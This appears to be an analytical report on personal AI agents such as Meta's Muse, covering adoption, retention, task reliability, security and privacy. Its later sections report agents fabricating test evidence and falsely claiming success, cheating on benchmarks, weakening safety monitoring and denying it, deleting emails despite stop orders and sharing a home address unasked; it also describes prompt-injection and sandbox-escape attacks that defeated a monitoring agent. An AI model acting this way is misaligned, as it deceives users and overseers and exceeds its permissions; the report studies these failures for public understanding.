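Later figures partly support Hunterbrook. 金融界's *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026), a Chinese report on research by Sensor Tower and the investment bank Morgan Stanley, gives an average of about 510,000 downloads a day for the 30 days to early December, nearly twice the rate in the first month. But downloads in the United States, Muse's first market, have fallen by more than a third. In the first six weeks, the United States supplied 94% of all downloads, or about 240,000 a day. Its share of the recent downloads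 was about 30%, or roughly 150,000 a day.

The worldwide increase came from new countries. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta expands Muse to the U.K*, reported the British launch on 24 November, and Muse is now also available in Canada, Japan, Singapore, Mexico, Australia and Brazil. Morgan Stanley estimates that these eight countries have more than 700 million people online. Meta could reach these people, but the estimate does not show how many of them use Muse.

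Downloads of even a successful app slow down, because the keenest people install it first and nobody needs to install it twice. A fall in American downloads of Muse therefore doesn't mean that American use is falling, but it does make continued growth in the United States depend increasingly on keeping existing users.

### Retention had improved by December

The newest evidence on whether people keep using these agents is favourable. Retention figures from 金融界 for late September and early December appear below, beside Sensor Tower's October averages for three chatbots.

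| Days after installing | Muse, 20 September | Muse, 4 December | Average of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | Not given | Not given |
| 3 | 40% | 51% | Not given | Not given |
| 7 | 30% | 45% | 19% | 43% |
| 14 | 23% | 37% | 16% | 38% |

The share of people returning to Muse the day after installing it did not change between September and December, so its first impression seems to be about as good as before. Retention improved mostly over the rest of the first week. For every 100 users on the day after installation, Muse had about 41 on the seventh day in September and 62 in December. Retention in the second week improved only slightly. For every 100 users on the seventh day, Muse had 77 on the fourteenth day in September and 82 in December.

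The rise may be due to a better product. Meta released its Muse Wonder model in the autumn, and Zuckerberg said in October that it had further improved engagement and retention. An agent that fails at its first real errand probably loses its user in the first few days, which is where most of the gain appeared. The mix of people installing the app may also have changed. The October report described the 30% and 23% as US figures, while 金融界 doesn't give a country for the December figures. If those include the new markets, part of the rise may come from the different users there. Meta could also have made Muse send notifications more often, which would give people more reasons to open the app.

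The dates are also somewhat imprecise. Muse had been out for only 12 days on 20 September, so nobody had used it for 14 days. The 14-day figure must describe people who installed the app around then, or come from slightly later. This doesn't affect the direction of the change. The change is large and appears on the third, seventh and fourteenth days.

The comparison with Facebook is not very informative, because many people who install it today have had an account for years and are moving to a new phone, while others avoided it for two decades. The comparison with chatbots is closer but has a similar flaw. Hundreds of millions of people had already installed ChatGPT by the autumn, so its new users were probably less enthusiastic than the first people to try Muse. ChatGPT also didn't message most of them first. Even so, Muse's advantage over the chatbots was large, at 11 percentage points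 after seven days, and the later increase widened it if the chatbots' figures stayed the same.

If the December rates hold in every country, people who installed Muse in the previous two weeks would alone account for nearly 4 million daily users, well above the mid-October total. As before, newcomers would make up a large share of daily users.

Fourteen days is also a short time in which to judge whether personal agents will become a lasting part of daily life. ChatGPT agent's decline took a few months. Muse's first users reach their ninetieth day on 7 December. The share of them who still give it errands then would be the best evidence available at that point on whether Muse has avoided a similar decline, and the share still doing so next September would be stronger evidence.

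### What people delegate, and who they are

Shopping may be the most common use of Muse, but no single task explains its popularity. Meta put the share of users who shop with it at more than a quarter. After shopping, people most often connect Muse to productivity tools and services such as email and calendar.

People are also connecting their bank accounts to Muse. Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts, told Meta that it had not seen comparable activity through its connector on any other service, though Zuckerberg gave no number. Connecting a bank account takes more effort and trust than asking a chatbot a question, and it is a better sign of serious interest than a download. However, people can connect an account on the first day and stop using the agent a week later.

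The best earlier study of what people delegate covers a different kind of product, the agent in Perplexity's Comet web browser. In December 2025, Jeremy Yang of Harvard and colleagues at Perplexity, an AI search company, analysed how people used it. Productivity and workflow tasks made up 36% of requests, learning and research made up 21%, and shopping made up much less. About 55% of requests were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. People in digital technology jobs were the largest occupational group, at 28% of adopters, and adoption was higher in richer and better educated countries.

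Comet's users had chosen an unfamiliar browser from an AI company, so they were almost certainly more technical than Muse's. That may explain why research was so prominent in Comet and shopping in Muse. What people delegate also depends on what each company has made easy. A browser agent is convenient for someone already reading a page, while Meta built Muse to check out with a stored card and has promoted it as a way to buy things. Neither set of figures is therefore a neutral measure of what the public wants from an agent.

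Neither source shows whether agents appeal to the people who could benefit most from help with errands, such as carers or people with several jobs. Meta's number of connected calendars would look the same if most belonged to software engineers who like trying new apps. A useful survey would ask a random sample of adults which errands they handed to an agent last month, whether the agent finished them, and whether they would notice if it disappeared. It would also need to include people who tried an agent and gave up, because a company's usage data seldom shows why people leave.

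### The other agents

Use of Dots and Google's agent is much harder to judge from the outside because they are part of ChatGPT and Gemini, respectively. Muse has its own app, so Sensor Tower can estimate how many people install and open it. An outside firm can also estimate how many people open ChatGPT, but that is very little help in working out how many of them have a dot.

Both also reached a wide audience too recently for retention figures to mean much. OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December, so by 5 December none of them had had it for a week. Google made its agent free in six countries on 17 November, so a 14-day retention figure could cover only people who started using it in the first few days. Earlier users of both products were paying subscribers, whose habits are a poor guide to those of ordinary households.

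OpenAI will turn Dots on by default for business customers in January, so the number of accounts with Dots enabled may soon be large. A count of people who approved or corrected a dot's work would be more useful.

Anthropic has limited Duet's audience by using a waitlist. Shao gives no user numbers. Shao suggests that a shortage of computing power could affect how fast Anthropic lets people in, although Anthropic has not linked the waitlist to a shortage. Early growth will therefore partly reflect Anthropic's decisions, so retention among the people it admits would be more informative.

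Amazon said in early 2026 that customers were having two to three times as many conversations with Alexa+ as with the original Alexa. They may have been delegating more, but they may also have been chatting more or rephrasing requests that had failed. Apple said in 2024 that people made 1.5 billion requests a day to Siri, but that figure predates the rebuilt Siri by two years and includes many timers and phone calls. The share of owners who use each assistant to complete an errand with several steps every week would be a much better measure of whether it has become a personal agent.

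### What Threads looked like after six weeks

Threads, Meta's rival to X, is a good reason not to judge Muse too early. It was the last app before Muse to pass 10 million US downloads within 40 days.

Meta launched Threads on 5 July 2023 and let people join with an existing Instagram account in a few taps. It had 100 million sign-ups within five days, and Zuckerberg said that the demand was mostly organic and that Meta had not yet turned on many promotions. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that daily users on Android phones peaked at 49 million on 7 July and fell to about 10 million a month later, a drop of nearly 80%. Zuckerberg told employees in late July that more than half of the people who signed up had stopped using it. Sign-up figures still looked excellent, partly because people could not at first delete a Threads profile without also deleting their Instagram account.

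Threads seemed on course to overtake X within months after its first week and looked like a failure by its sixth, but it then recovered slowly. Meta added a web version and better search, showed Threads posts to people on Instagram, and opened the service in the European Union in December 2023. Threads had just under 100 million monthly users in October 2023, more than 300 million by the end of 2024 and more than 400 million in August 2025. On the October 2026 call, more than three years after the launch, Zuckerberg said it had overtaken X in monthly users.

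Muse has started better than Threads did on engagement and retention, which matter most. Zuckerberg said both were more than twice the level at which Threads began. The claim is plausible. Threads had ten million daily Android users out of more than 100 million sign-ups, or about 10% before adding iPhone users, while Muse had 25%. But Threads lost users so quickly that twice its starting level is a low target. It is more encouraging that Muse's daily use was still rising in its sixth week, when that of Threads had collapsed.

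The recovery of Threads is limited evidence that people will return to Muse, because the two products give people different reasons to come back. A social network becomes more interesting as other people join, so someone who gave up on Threads in August 2023 could return a year later and find friends there. Muse doesn't yet gain much from having more users, though Zuckerberg hopes that "billions of Muses in a network" will get more done by working together. Someone who returns to an agent after a year will find a better model, but also expired permissions and outdated notes about their life. Meta could also keep Threads running cheaply while it waited for users to return, whereas Zuckerberg describes Muse as "very compute-intensive to run".

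## Do they complete everyday tasks correctly?

Reviewers who gave the new agents real errands were mostly impressed, especially with Muse. But each tried at most a few dozen tasks, and a reviewer can easily miss the worst kind of mistake, where the agent reports success when it has failed. Tests of the underlying models suggest that they can do a lot of useful work but that someone still needs to check it.

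### Why long errands are hard

Moving a dentist's appointment can easily take an agent 30 steps, counting every click and form field. The agent has to find the confirmation email, sign in to the practice's website, list the free times, compare them with the calendar, choose one, confirm it, update the calendar entry and tell whoever was going to collect the children.

If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the errand succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 30-step errand about 55% of the time, and raising the per-step rate to 99.5% increases that to about 86%.

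| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 86% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

An agent that completes 95% of its 30-step errands can make only about one mistake in every 585 steps. This is one reason an assistant can do well in a short demonstration and then disappoint at home. It also means a small improvement in a model can make an agent much better at long errands.

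The formula is usually too pessimistic, because agents can correct their mistakes. If an agent gets 2% of steps wrong but corrects three-quarters of those errors, only 0.5% of steps stay wrong. It then completes 86% of its 30-step errands instead of 55%.

Steps also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose half of a person's errands are on well-built websites where the agent gets every step right, and the other half are on awkward ones where it gets 96% of steps right. It still gets 98% of steps right on average, but it now completes about 65% of errands. The user can learn which websites cause trouble and do those errands themselves.

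Silent errors are the main reason this isn't reassuring. If the agent can't sign in to the dentist's website, it reports the problem and the user loses a few minutes. But when it books the right time at the practice's other branch, every later step succeeds and the calendar entry looks fine, so nobody notices the mistake until the user arrives at the wrong building.

Suppose an agent takes on 100 errands. It completes 86 correctly, reports problems with 10 and wrongly reports success on the other four. Its owner receives 90 reports of success and can't tell which four are false without checking. Checking all 90 would take an hour and a half at a minute each. Most people would sensibly skip the check for a grocery order, but not for a tax payment.

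### Errors that look like success

Programmers have relied on capable agents for longer than households have, and some have described silent errors in detail. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, Luu recalls asking OpenAI's Codex in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several obviously wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video as proof, and it showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried the same thing by hand, he found that the demonstration was fake. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that produced the expected failure.

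*Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a more recent and less elaborate case, in which a coding agent claimed its tests had passed when the latest test run was an old one from a different version of the code. Meiklejohn wrote 52 new automatic safeguards in two weeks, each in response to something the agent had just done. One blocks the agent from submitting code unless the tests have run since the last change.

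That safeguard would also suit household errands, because it relies on evidence other than the agent's report. An agent might click "Submit" on a school form and report the job done, even though the website had rejected the form and put the error message further down the page. A confirmation number or an email from the school would be much better evidence. But some errands produce no such evidence. If a restaurant takes a booking by phone and sends no confirmation, the user has only the agent's account of the call.

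Despite the silent errors, Luu found the experience useful enough overall to start using coding agents much more. Luu could also check the agent's claim by reproducing the bug, which mainly takes skill. But someone who asks an agent to compare two health insurance plans may have no practical way to check the answer without reading both policies, which they wanted to avoid.

### What reviewers found when they tried Muse

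The most thorough of the favourable tests is Tan (2026), *I Gave My Life Over to Meta’s A.I. Agent*, in the New York Times. Tan used Muse constantly for two weeks, connected it to bank accounts and email, and gave it dozens of tasks, including ordering groceries, scheduling meetings and choosing fantasy football line-ups. Muse also phoned Tan's dental insurer, gave the membership number, answered a security question, waited on hold and then put Tan through to a representative. Tan concluded that Muse was the most useful AI app they had ever used.

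The insurance call was a good errand for an agent because Muse did the tedious part and Tan handled the conversation, where a misunderstanding could have been expensive. Any mistake by Muse would also have been obvious at once, since a representative was either on the line or not. The call shows that Muse can save time on the phone, but not that it could have settled a disputed claim on its own.

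Shorter tests were also positive. Tom's Guide's *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks, from reminders to trip alerts* expressed amazement at how well Muse "handled everything". Radochia (2026), who had been slow to see the benefits of AI, recommended in *I tried Meta Muse for a week* that newcomers start with Muse, partly because it didn't need carefully worded prompts. TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* predicted in its headline that personal agents would probably change the world.

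Even if all ten of the Tom's Guide automations worked, the agent could still be fairly unreliable. An agent that completes only 74% of such tasks will get ten in a row right about one time in 20. Reminders and trip alerts are also among the easier things to automate, because they have few steps and most of them don't change anything in an outside account.

Muse did worse when a reviewer tested it against a target of $1,000, the amount Meta's chief AI officer had said it could save people. In TechRadar's *Meta's chief AI officer says its Muse AI can save you $1,000*, the reviewer saved $35. That is far less than promised, but the agent didn't necessarily make a mistake. Possible savings vary by household, from perhaps $35 for one with few subscriptions and a cheap phone contract to far more than $1,000 for one with three forgotten gym memberships. To find out whether Muse missed any savings,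 a tester would need someone such as an accountant to go through the same bills.

### Dots, Duet and Google's agent

Every, a technology publication that also makes software, tested Dots early. The dot gave a useful warning about a scheduling conflict, which is the sort of help OpenAI promises, but it also repeatedly asked for permission and missed messages. The repeated requests take up attention that the agent was supposed to save. The missed messages are worse, because someone who trusts a dot to watch their inbox will check it less often.

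Ortiz, the sceptical reporter won over by Dots' unprompted notices, had a much better experience. Both accounts could be accurate, because Ortiz judged only the notices that the dot raised, and those could have been excellent even if it missed others. To find what it missed, a reviewer would have to read the whole inbox and list everything that deserved a notice before looking at what the dot had flagged. A reviewer could do this for a week's email in an afternoon, and readers would learn more from it than from another list of notices that pleased the reviewer.

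Every's opinion of personal agents has improved. In July 2025 its staff tested ChatGPT agent on jobs such as reviewing the design of the company's websites and preparing a daily briefing on AI news. Every called the product impressive but said its staff would not yet reach for it in their own work. This autumn it described Duet as the first personal agent it would call a "pro tool", though it said the "plumbing" was still unfinished.

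Duet's waitlist has limited outside testing, but Anthropic itself says that Duet can misjudge what is urgent, according to *What Claude Duet means for your workday* (Owen, 2026), which draws on a report in The Verge. Owen advises new users to start with low-stakes tasks and keep checking how Duet ranks things. This is sound advice, but it makes the morning briefing less useful, since a user who has to read every email to check the ranking doesn't need the briefing.

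Woodward's minivan anecdote is no substitute for an independent test of Google's agent, which would also count the calls to dealerships that ended badly.

### Meta's claim about better memory and persistence

Meta says that its newer models have made Muse more reliable. *Muse Wonder*, published on 12 October 2026, introduced two terms for what a personal agent needs. "Active Memory" means remembering important facts about a user across conversations and retrieving them when they matter. "Active Focus" means persisting with a difficult goal despite obstacles, by trying other approaches and adapting to new information, and asking the user when something is unclear. Meta measures Active Focus with a test called FocusBench.

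Errands are too varied for any company to train for individually, so it matters how well a model does on tasks its training did not target. In its October announcement, Meta compared its models' scores on the kinds of task it had targeted in the later stages of training with their scores on tasks it had not. Muse Wonder Full, the strongest version, did better on the untargeted tasks than expected from the trend for an earlier Muse Spark model, so the improvement was not limited to the kinds of work Meta had targeted.

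Most Muse users did not get that model. Meta planned to give Muse Wonder to subscribers first and to use it to develop specialised models for everyone else. On 6 November, Meta announced that it was releasing the specialised models to all users of Muse and Meta AI, its chatbot. According to Meta's figures, reported in *Meta 推出基于 Muse Wonder 训练的现有模型专用版本* (杨, 2026) for the Chinese technology site DoNews, the upgraded models in Muse forget information needed to reach a goal 2.4 times less than before, and their completion rate is 67% higher when something unexpected happens during an everyday task.

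Both figures compare the new models with the old ones, so neither shows how often Muse succeeds now. A fall by a factor of 2.4 could mean that Muse used to forget something important in 24% of tasks and now does so in 10%, which would still make it too unreliable to trust with a birthday party. It could also mean that the rate fell from 2.4% to 1%, a change most people would hardly notice.

The 67% figure has the same problem. If it is a relative increase, the completion rate might have risen from 30% to 50%, or from 54% to 90%. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so one that rose by 67% must have started at 60% or less. The earlier Muse therefore failed at least 40% of the time when something unexpected happened in Meta's test. If Meta meant 67 percentage points, the old rate was 33% or less. Either way, the people who praised Muse in September were using an agent that often failed when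 an errand didn't go as expected.

The increase also applies only to tasks in which something unexpected happens, which might be a small share of the total. Suppose these are one task in five, and Muse completes 95% of the others. If its completion rate on the unexpected ones rises from 45% to 75%, its rate on all tasks rises from 85% to 91%. That would still be valuable, since it would remove two-fifths of the failures.

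### Benchmarks of everyday tasks

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and scores the results, so it avoids the main weakness of reviews. But it is hard to make the tasks realistic without letting hundreds of test runs make real restaurant bookings and purchases.

In January 2025, Operator's model completed 38% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 72% of the tasks in a revised version, roughly the same share as people. But the desktop software in this test stays the same from one run to the next and isn't designed to block automated users.

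*ClawBench* (2026) instead tests agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live websites, such as making a purchase, booking an appointment or applying for a job. The agent goes through the same steps as a customer, but software blocks the final submission so that no order goes through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only a third of the tasks. The same model had matched people on desktop software, so much of the difficulty seems to come from the websites. Far stronger models have appeared since, so this score is not an estimate of what Muse or Dots can do today.

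*Gaia2* (2026), from researchers at Meta, comes closest to the work of a personal agent. It simulates a phone with email, messages, a calendar, shopping and other apps, and the situation changes while the agent is working. In one scenario, the agent asks colleagues who is ordering the taxi and must order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes. Other scenarios contain ambiguous requests or tools that fail. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had the best overall score, at 42%, but failed on the tasks where timing mattered. Newer models are still worth testing for this weakness, because thinking for longer can often improve a model's answer but also delays it.

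None of these benchmarks tests an agent over several weeks. An agent that gets a weekly grocery order right 95% of the time will get eight in a row right only about two-thirds of the time, and customers will probably remember the mistakes.

### How the underlying models do at office work

The newest evidence on the models themselves comes mostly from professional work. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work as a research group. Epoch staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of a colleague. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. No model met the full standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

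An average of 82% may be close to success for a research report, since a colleague can use the good parts and repair the rest. It would be less useful for many errands, where one mistake can make the whole task fail. If an agent finds the right gym contract, works out the notice period and writes a cancellation letter, but sends it to the wrong address, the user is still paying for the gym.

Epoch AI also found that the models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. Both habits limit how much an agent can gain by checking its own work. The calculation in which an agent repaired three-quarters of its errors assumed that it could recognise them, but a model reviewing its own work may miss an error for the same reason it made it.

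Office research is harder than most errands in that it requires judgement about which findings matter, whereas a phone charger either fits the phone or doesn't. When Every tested GPT-6.2, it similarly found the model efficient at "bounded tasks" but without enough judgement and follow-through for the most valuable work. Fortune (2026) had reported much the same in February, before any of the labs' personal agents came out, when Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, said that most successful agents needed frequent check-ins from people or did only tightly limited tasks.

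In other ways, errands are harder. Office tasks usually come with written instructions and the necessary documents, but a request to book somewhere nice for a parent's 70th birthday doesn't, and the right choice depends on details such as who can manage stairs and which brothers aren't speaking to each other. Holiday planning is probably the errand most like Epoch AI's research tasks, because there are hundreds of options and no single right answer. An agent that stops at its first decent idea will book an acceptable hotel, and the family may never find out that a better one was available for less money.

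### How often models cheat

Some models also take shortcuts that make a task look finished when it isn't. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security start-up Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat across 25 test scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rates were much higher for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

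These figures don't show how often a personal agent would cheat on an errand. A test of cheating needs tasks where the agent has both the opportunity and an incentive to cheat, and many errands offer no incentive. Adding a meeting to a calendar, for example, is as easy as pretending to. The incentive is strongest when the agent would otherwise have to report failure. An agent that has spent an hour trying to get a refund might report that the shop has promised one, when the shop has only promised to look into it.

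The gap between models matters more for households than any single cheating rate. One of the strongest models hardly cheats, so cheating is clearly avoidable in capable agents. But a company that runs a free agent for millions of people has a good reason to use a smaller, cheaper model for routine work, and Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's cheaper line. Google's agent in the United States runs on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so neither of the two Google results applies to it directly. Someone choosing an agent would need the score for the model that will handle their errands, with the product's own checks switched on.

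## Are they safe to trust with accounts, money and private data?

Researchers have broken into Muse more than once since Meta released it. The known break-ins were demonstrations, and fixes followed, but users have also complained that Muse gave a stranger a home address and read private messages without permission. An agent that can only read a little-used email account can't do much harm, but anyone who connects their main email and bank accounts is relying on safeguards that researchers have already got past.

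Four things can go wrong. An outsider can trick the agent or break into it. The agent can do more than its user meant it to. The company can use the data in ways the user didn't expect. The agent can put the company's commercial interests ahead of the user's. Better security keeps intruders out, but it won't stop a company from rewriting its privacy policy or an agent from favoring shops that pay the company.

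### Instructions planted by outsiders

A language model receives the user's request, its own notes and the email it is reading as one stream of text. It cannot always tell which parts come from someone allowed to give it instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions in an email or web page to get the model to follow them as if they came from the user.

In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to a dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. An attacker can't trick an agent into leaking data if it has no way to send anything, or if it reads only its user's own notes. But most useful errands need all three. To chase a refund, for example, an agent has to read the shop's email, look up the order and reply. If the agent can also make payments, a successful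 attack can take the user's money as well as expose their data.

Meta's security engineers published a similar rule in October 2025. They advised that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the power to change things or communicate with the outside world. Muse has all three, so its safety depends heavily on the checks around it.

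In 2025, the security firm Radware demonstrated such an attack on the research feature in OpenAI's ChatGPT. It hid instructions in an email to a user who had connected the feature to Gmail. When the user asked ChatGPT to go through their inbox, ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions and sent personal details to an outside server. The user clicked nothing, and because the leak happened on OpenAI's computers, nothing on the user's own machine would have revealed it. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published its work.

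Anthropic has published some of the clearest measurements. When it tested its first browser agent in August 2025, attacks using planted instructions succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defences and 11.2% with them. In November 2025, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 1% in a different browser test, which Anthropic said was still a meaningful risk. The same model did worse on a broader test from Gray Swan, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

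If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that the model consistently resisted some kinds of attack and was weak against others. Today's agents run on newer models, so attacks on them probably succeed less often. But attackers can send the same email to many agents. An email that reached 10 million agents and fooled one in 10,000 would still have 1,000 victims.

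Low attack success rates also tend to rise when attackers are determined. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was unlikely ever to be completely solved.

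### OpenClaw's early warnings

OpenClaw's users ran into most of these problems months before the labs launched their agents. In January 2026, its developers patched a flaw that let an attacker take over an installation after its owner clicked one malicious link. Internet scans found tens of thousands of installations that strangers could reach, often because the owners had not configured them properly. The security firm Koi checked 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public directory and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. Many of these tried to install password-stealing software.

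In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler, Yen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, file storage and a chat server, and 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners. One refused to reveal a social security number from an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when asked to.

The labs spare their users this work, but each puts many people's accounts in one company's data centres. A professional team probably defends those data centres better than a hobbyist defends a home computer, but one serious flaw could expose far more people.

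### Break-ins at Muse

Most of the public evidence about the labs' agents concerns Muse, but that doesn't mean the others are safer. Muse has had millions of users for longer, and Meta pays outsiders to attack it, while most Dots users have had theirs for only a few days.

Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports that Meta's engineers found several serious flaws in the weeks before the release. At least one could have let an ordinary user break out of their own cloud computer and reach sensitive Meta databases. The problem reached Zuckerberg, and teams worked nights and weekends to fix it. An anonymous Meta employee described "half-baked protections" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Koebler notes that a security push like this isn't necessarily unusual before a big launch. One employee's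 account of colleagues' fears is weak evidence that a breach will happen, but an internal post by three Meta executives confirms the rush and dates the start of the work to 27 August, 12 days before the launch.

Two weeks after the launch, the security researcher Patrick Wardle published a flaw in Muse's new Mac app that let malicious software already running on a Mac take control of the owner's agent. He used a hijacked agent to find the location of a linked iPhone. According to *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026), Meta fixed the app within a day, and the flaw did not defeat the protections on the cloud computer. Still, an attacker who had already got into the Mac would have gained access to whatever the agent could reach, which may be much more than the laptop holds.

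That same week, another researcher's discovery of a security flaw led Meta to add a clearer warning inside Muse. The flaw could have given an attacker access to a user's cloud computer, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), citing The Information.

The most thorough attack came from the security firm NebuSec in November. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) describes how a web page that Muse opened could copy the user's conversations and memories to an outside server without triggering an approval request. The page could also alter those memories, which might mislead the agent on later tasks. The researchers then combined a flaw in Muse's browser with one in the Linux operating system and took over the whole cloud computer, including its saved files and credentials.

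NebuSec says it published its findings after Muse's team had fixed all the flaws. Meta has not publicly confirmed this, and NebuSec's account does not establish whether anyone used the flaws against real users before they were fixed.

### How well the safeguards held

NebuSec's demonstration is a good test of Meta's design because Meta had planned for such an attack. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) says Meta built the system to "assume the agent may be under attack" and to limit the damage.

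Keeping credentials away from the agent stops the simplest thefts, but the passwords were on the same cloud computer as the agent, behind a software barrier. NebuSec reached them by taking over the machine. A model better at recognising planted instructions would not have prevented this, because the last stages of the attack used ordinary software bugs.

Sentinel, the second agent that must approve Muse's traffic, also ran on that machine, and NebuSec gained control of it too. Before that, the private conversations had already been sent out without the user being asked. NebuSec said each control worked as designed, which suggests the design left gaps between the controls. A checker on separate hardware would be harder to take over, though it would add cost and delay.

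NebuSec did not reach the shared server or anyone else's machine, so a real attacker would have had to get each victim's agent to open a malicious page. Meta's bounties reflect how much this separation between users matters. It pays up to $300,000 for the most serious flaws, such as an escape from the cloud computer, and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. These amounts suggest that the attacks are difficult but that Meta considers them possible.

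Approval requests are the last defence, but Anthropic found with Claude Code that people read them less carefully the more they receive. If an agent sends ten requests a day and one in 5,000 is harmful, the user will see a harmful one about every 500 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. An agent under an attacker's influence could also describe its action misleadingly, so the request should show the recipient, message and price taken directly from the pending action.

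An agent's requests for approval also have to be compulsory. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and wait for confirmation. The inbox was so large that the software condensed its earlier conversation to save space and lost that instruction. It began deleting emails in bulk and continued, despite messages telling it to stop, until Yue reached the computer. If separate software enforces a rule, the rule still applies even when it drops out of the model's input.

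### When the agent goes too far

Yue's agent did damage without an attacker, and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* describes two cases in which Muse did too. In one, a man said he had asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a poor price, gave the buyer the man's home address, and did not tell him that the buyer had arrived. The buyer had driven for half an hour and left with nothing.

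Muse presumably shared the address to arrange a collection. A friend helping with the sale might have shared it too, but would probably have asked first. Muse is supposed to ask before sensitive actions, so if the man's account is accurate, either the check failed or Muse did not treat a home address in a sales chat as sensitive. No list of risky actions will cover every case, because sharing an address is harmless when ordering a pizza but potentially dangerous when messaging a stranger.

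In the other case, a technology columnist reported that Muse read messages on his computer without explicit permission. Columbus says that the Mac app gets access to Messages only if the user allows it. Both statements could be true, because someone may give an app broad access during set-up and still be surprised when it opens a particular conversation weeks later. Asking permission for each task would match people's expectations better than asking once for the whole app, but users would have to answer more questions.

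OpenAI has published many more cases of its own agents misbehaving, 19 by mid-October according to Fortune. In June, for example, one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Most of the cases date from May or June, before Dots came out, so at most a minority could have involved Dots. They are better evidence of how OpenAI's models can behave than of how the product does. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents falsely denied doing so.

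None of that resembles selling a keyboard, but an agent can make the same mistake with household tasks. A person who says "sort out my phone bill" wants a lower price but may not want a new two-year contract. A persistent agent can treat the instruction as permission for anything that gets the job done. The labs are trying to make agents more persistent, so stronger models may need firmer limits.

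### What the companies may do with the data

Muse has no ads, and Meta promises not to share people's Muse conversations, or the data on their cloud computers, with its advertising systems. But Meta uses people's interactions with Muse to train its models unless they opt out.

Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, distinguishes between protections that rest on company policy and those built into the system. Meta can read what is on a user's cloud computer, so its promise about advertising depends on Meta keeping its word. Muse Confidential VM is supposed to change that by encrypting the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. Meta announced it for later in 2026, but no release had been reported by early December. It will also need to protect data that leaves the machine, because in the launch design, as Sheasha explains, Muse sends some data elsewhere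 for the language model to process.

Even with a perfect version, Meta could still learn about some purchases without looking at the conversation. Many shops already report sales to Meta to measure whether their ads work, so if Muse buys a pram, Meta could learn about it from the shop.

The other labs have similar general policies on training. OpenAI trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and since 2025 Anthropic has asked consumers to choose whether to allow it. Google said in January 2026 that it doesn't train Gemini directly on people's Gmail inboxes, but does train it on their prompts and Gemini's answers. Those answers can quote emails, so some inbox text could still be used in training. Anthropic promised in February to keep Claude free of ads. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT that month, but only in the free version and Go, neither of which includes Dots.

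Muse also affects people who never signed up. Krištopaitytė (2026) points out in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that Muse's memory can cover its users' friends, family and other contacts. In Meta's own dinner party example, Muse has to remember the guests' dietary restrictions. A guest who mentioned an allergy to the host did not agree to tell Meta, and can't open the host's settings to delete it. Walsh (2026) goes further in *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network*, saying that Muse builds profiles of people's relationships and updates them hourly. Walsh is a hostile critic who relies partly on TIME's reporting. But an agent that plans dinners does need some record of who knows whom, so the argument is mainly about how much it keeps and who can use it.

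Employers have a similar problem. An employee can connect a work inbox to Muse in minutes, and Columbus found that Muse gives a company's security team no central way to see these connections. The company could have confidential contracts on Meta's servers without knowing it.

### Whose side the agent is on

*Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, an analysis by the American privacy group EPIC, warns that AI agents today don't have a lawyer's duty to act in a client's interest, even though the word "agent" suggests they do.

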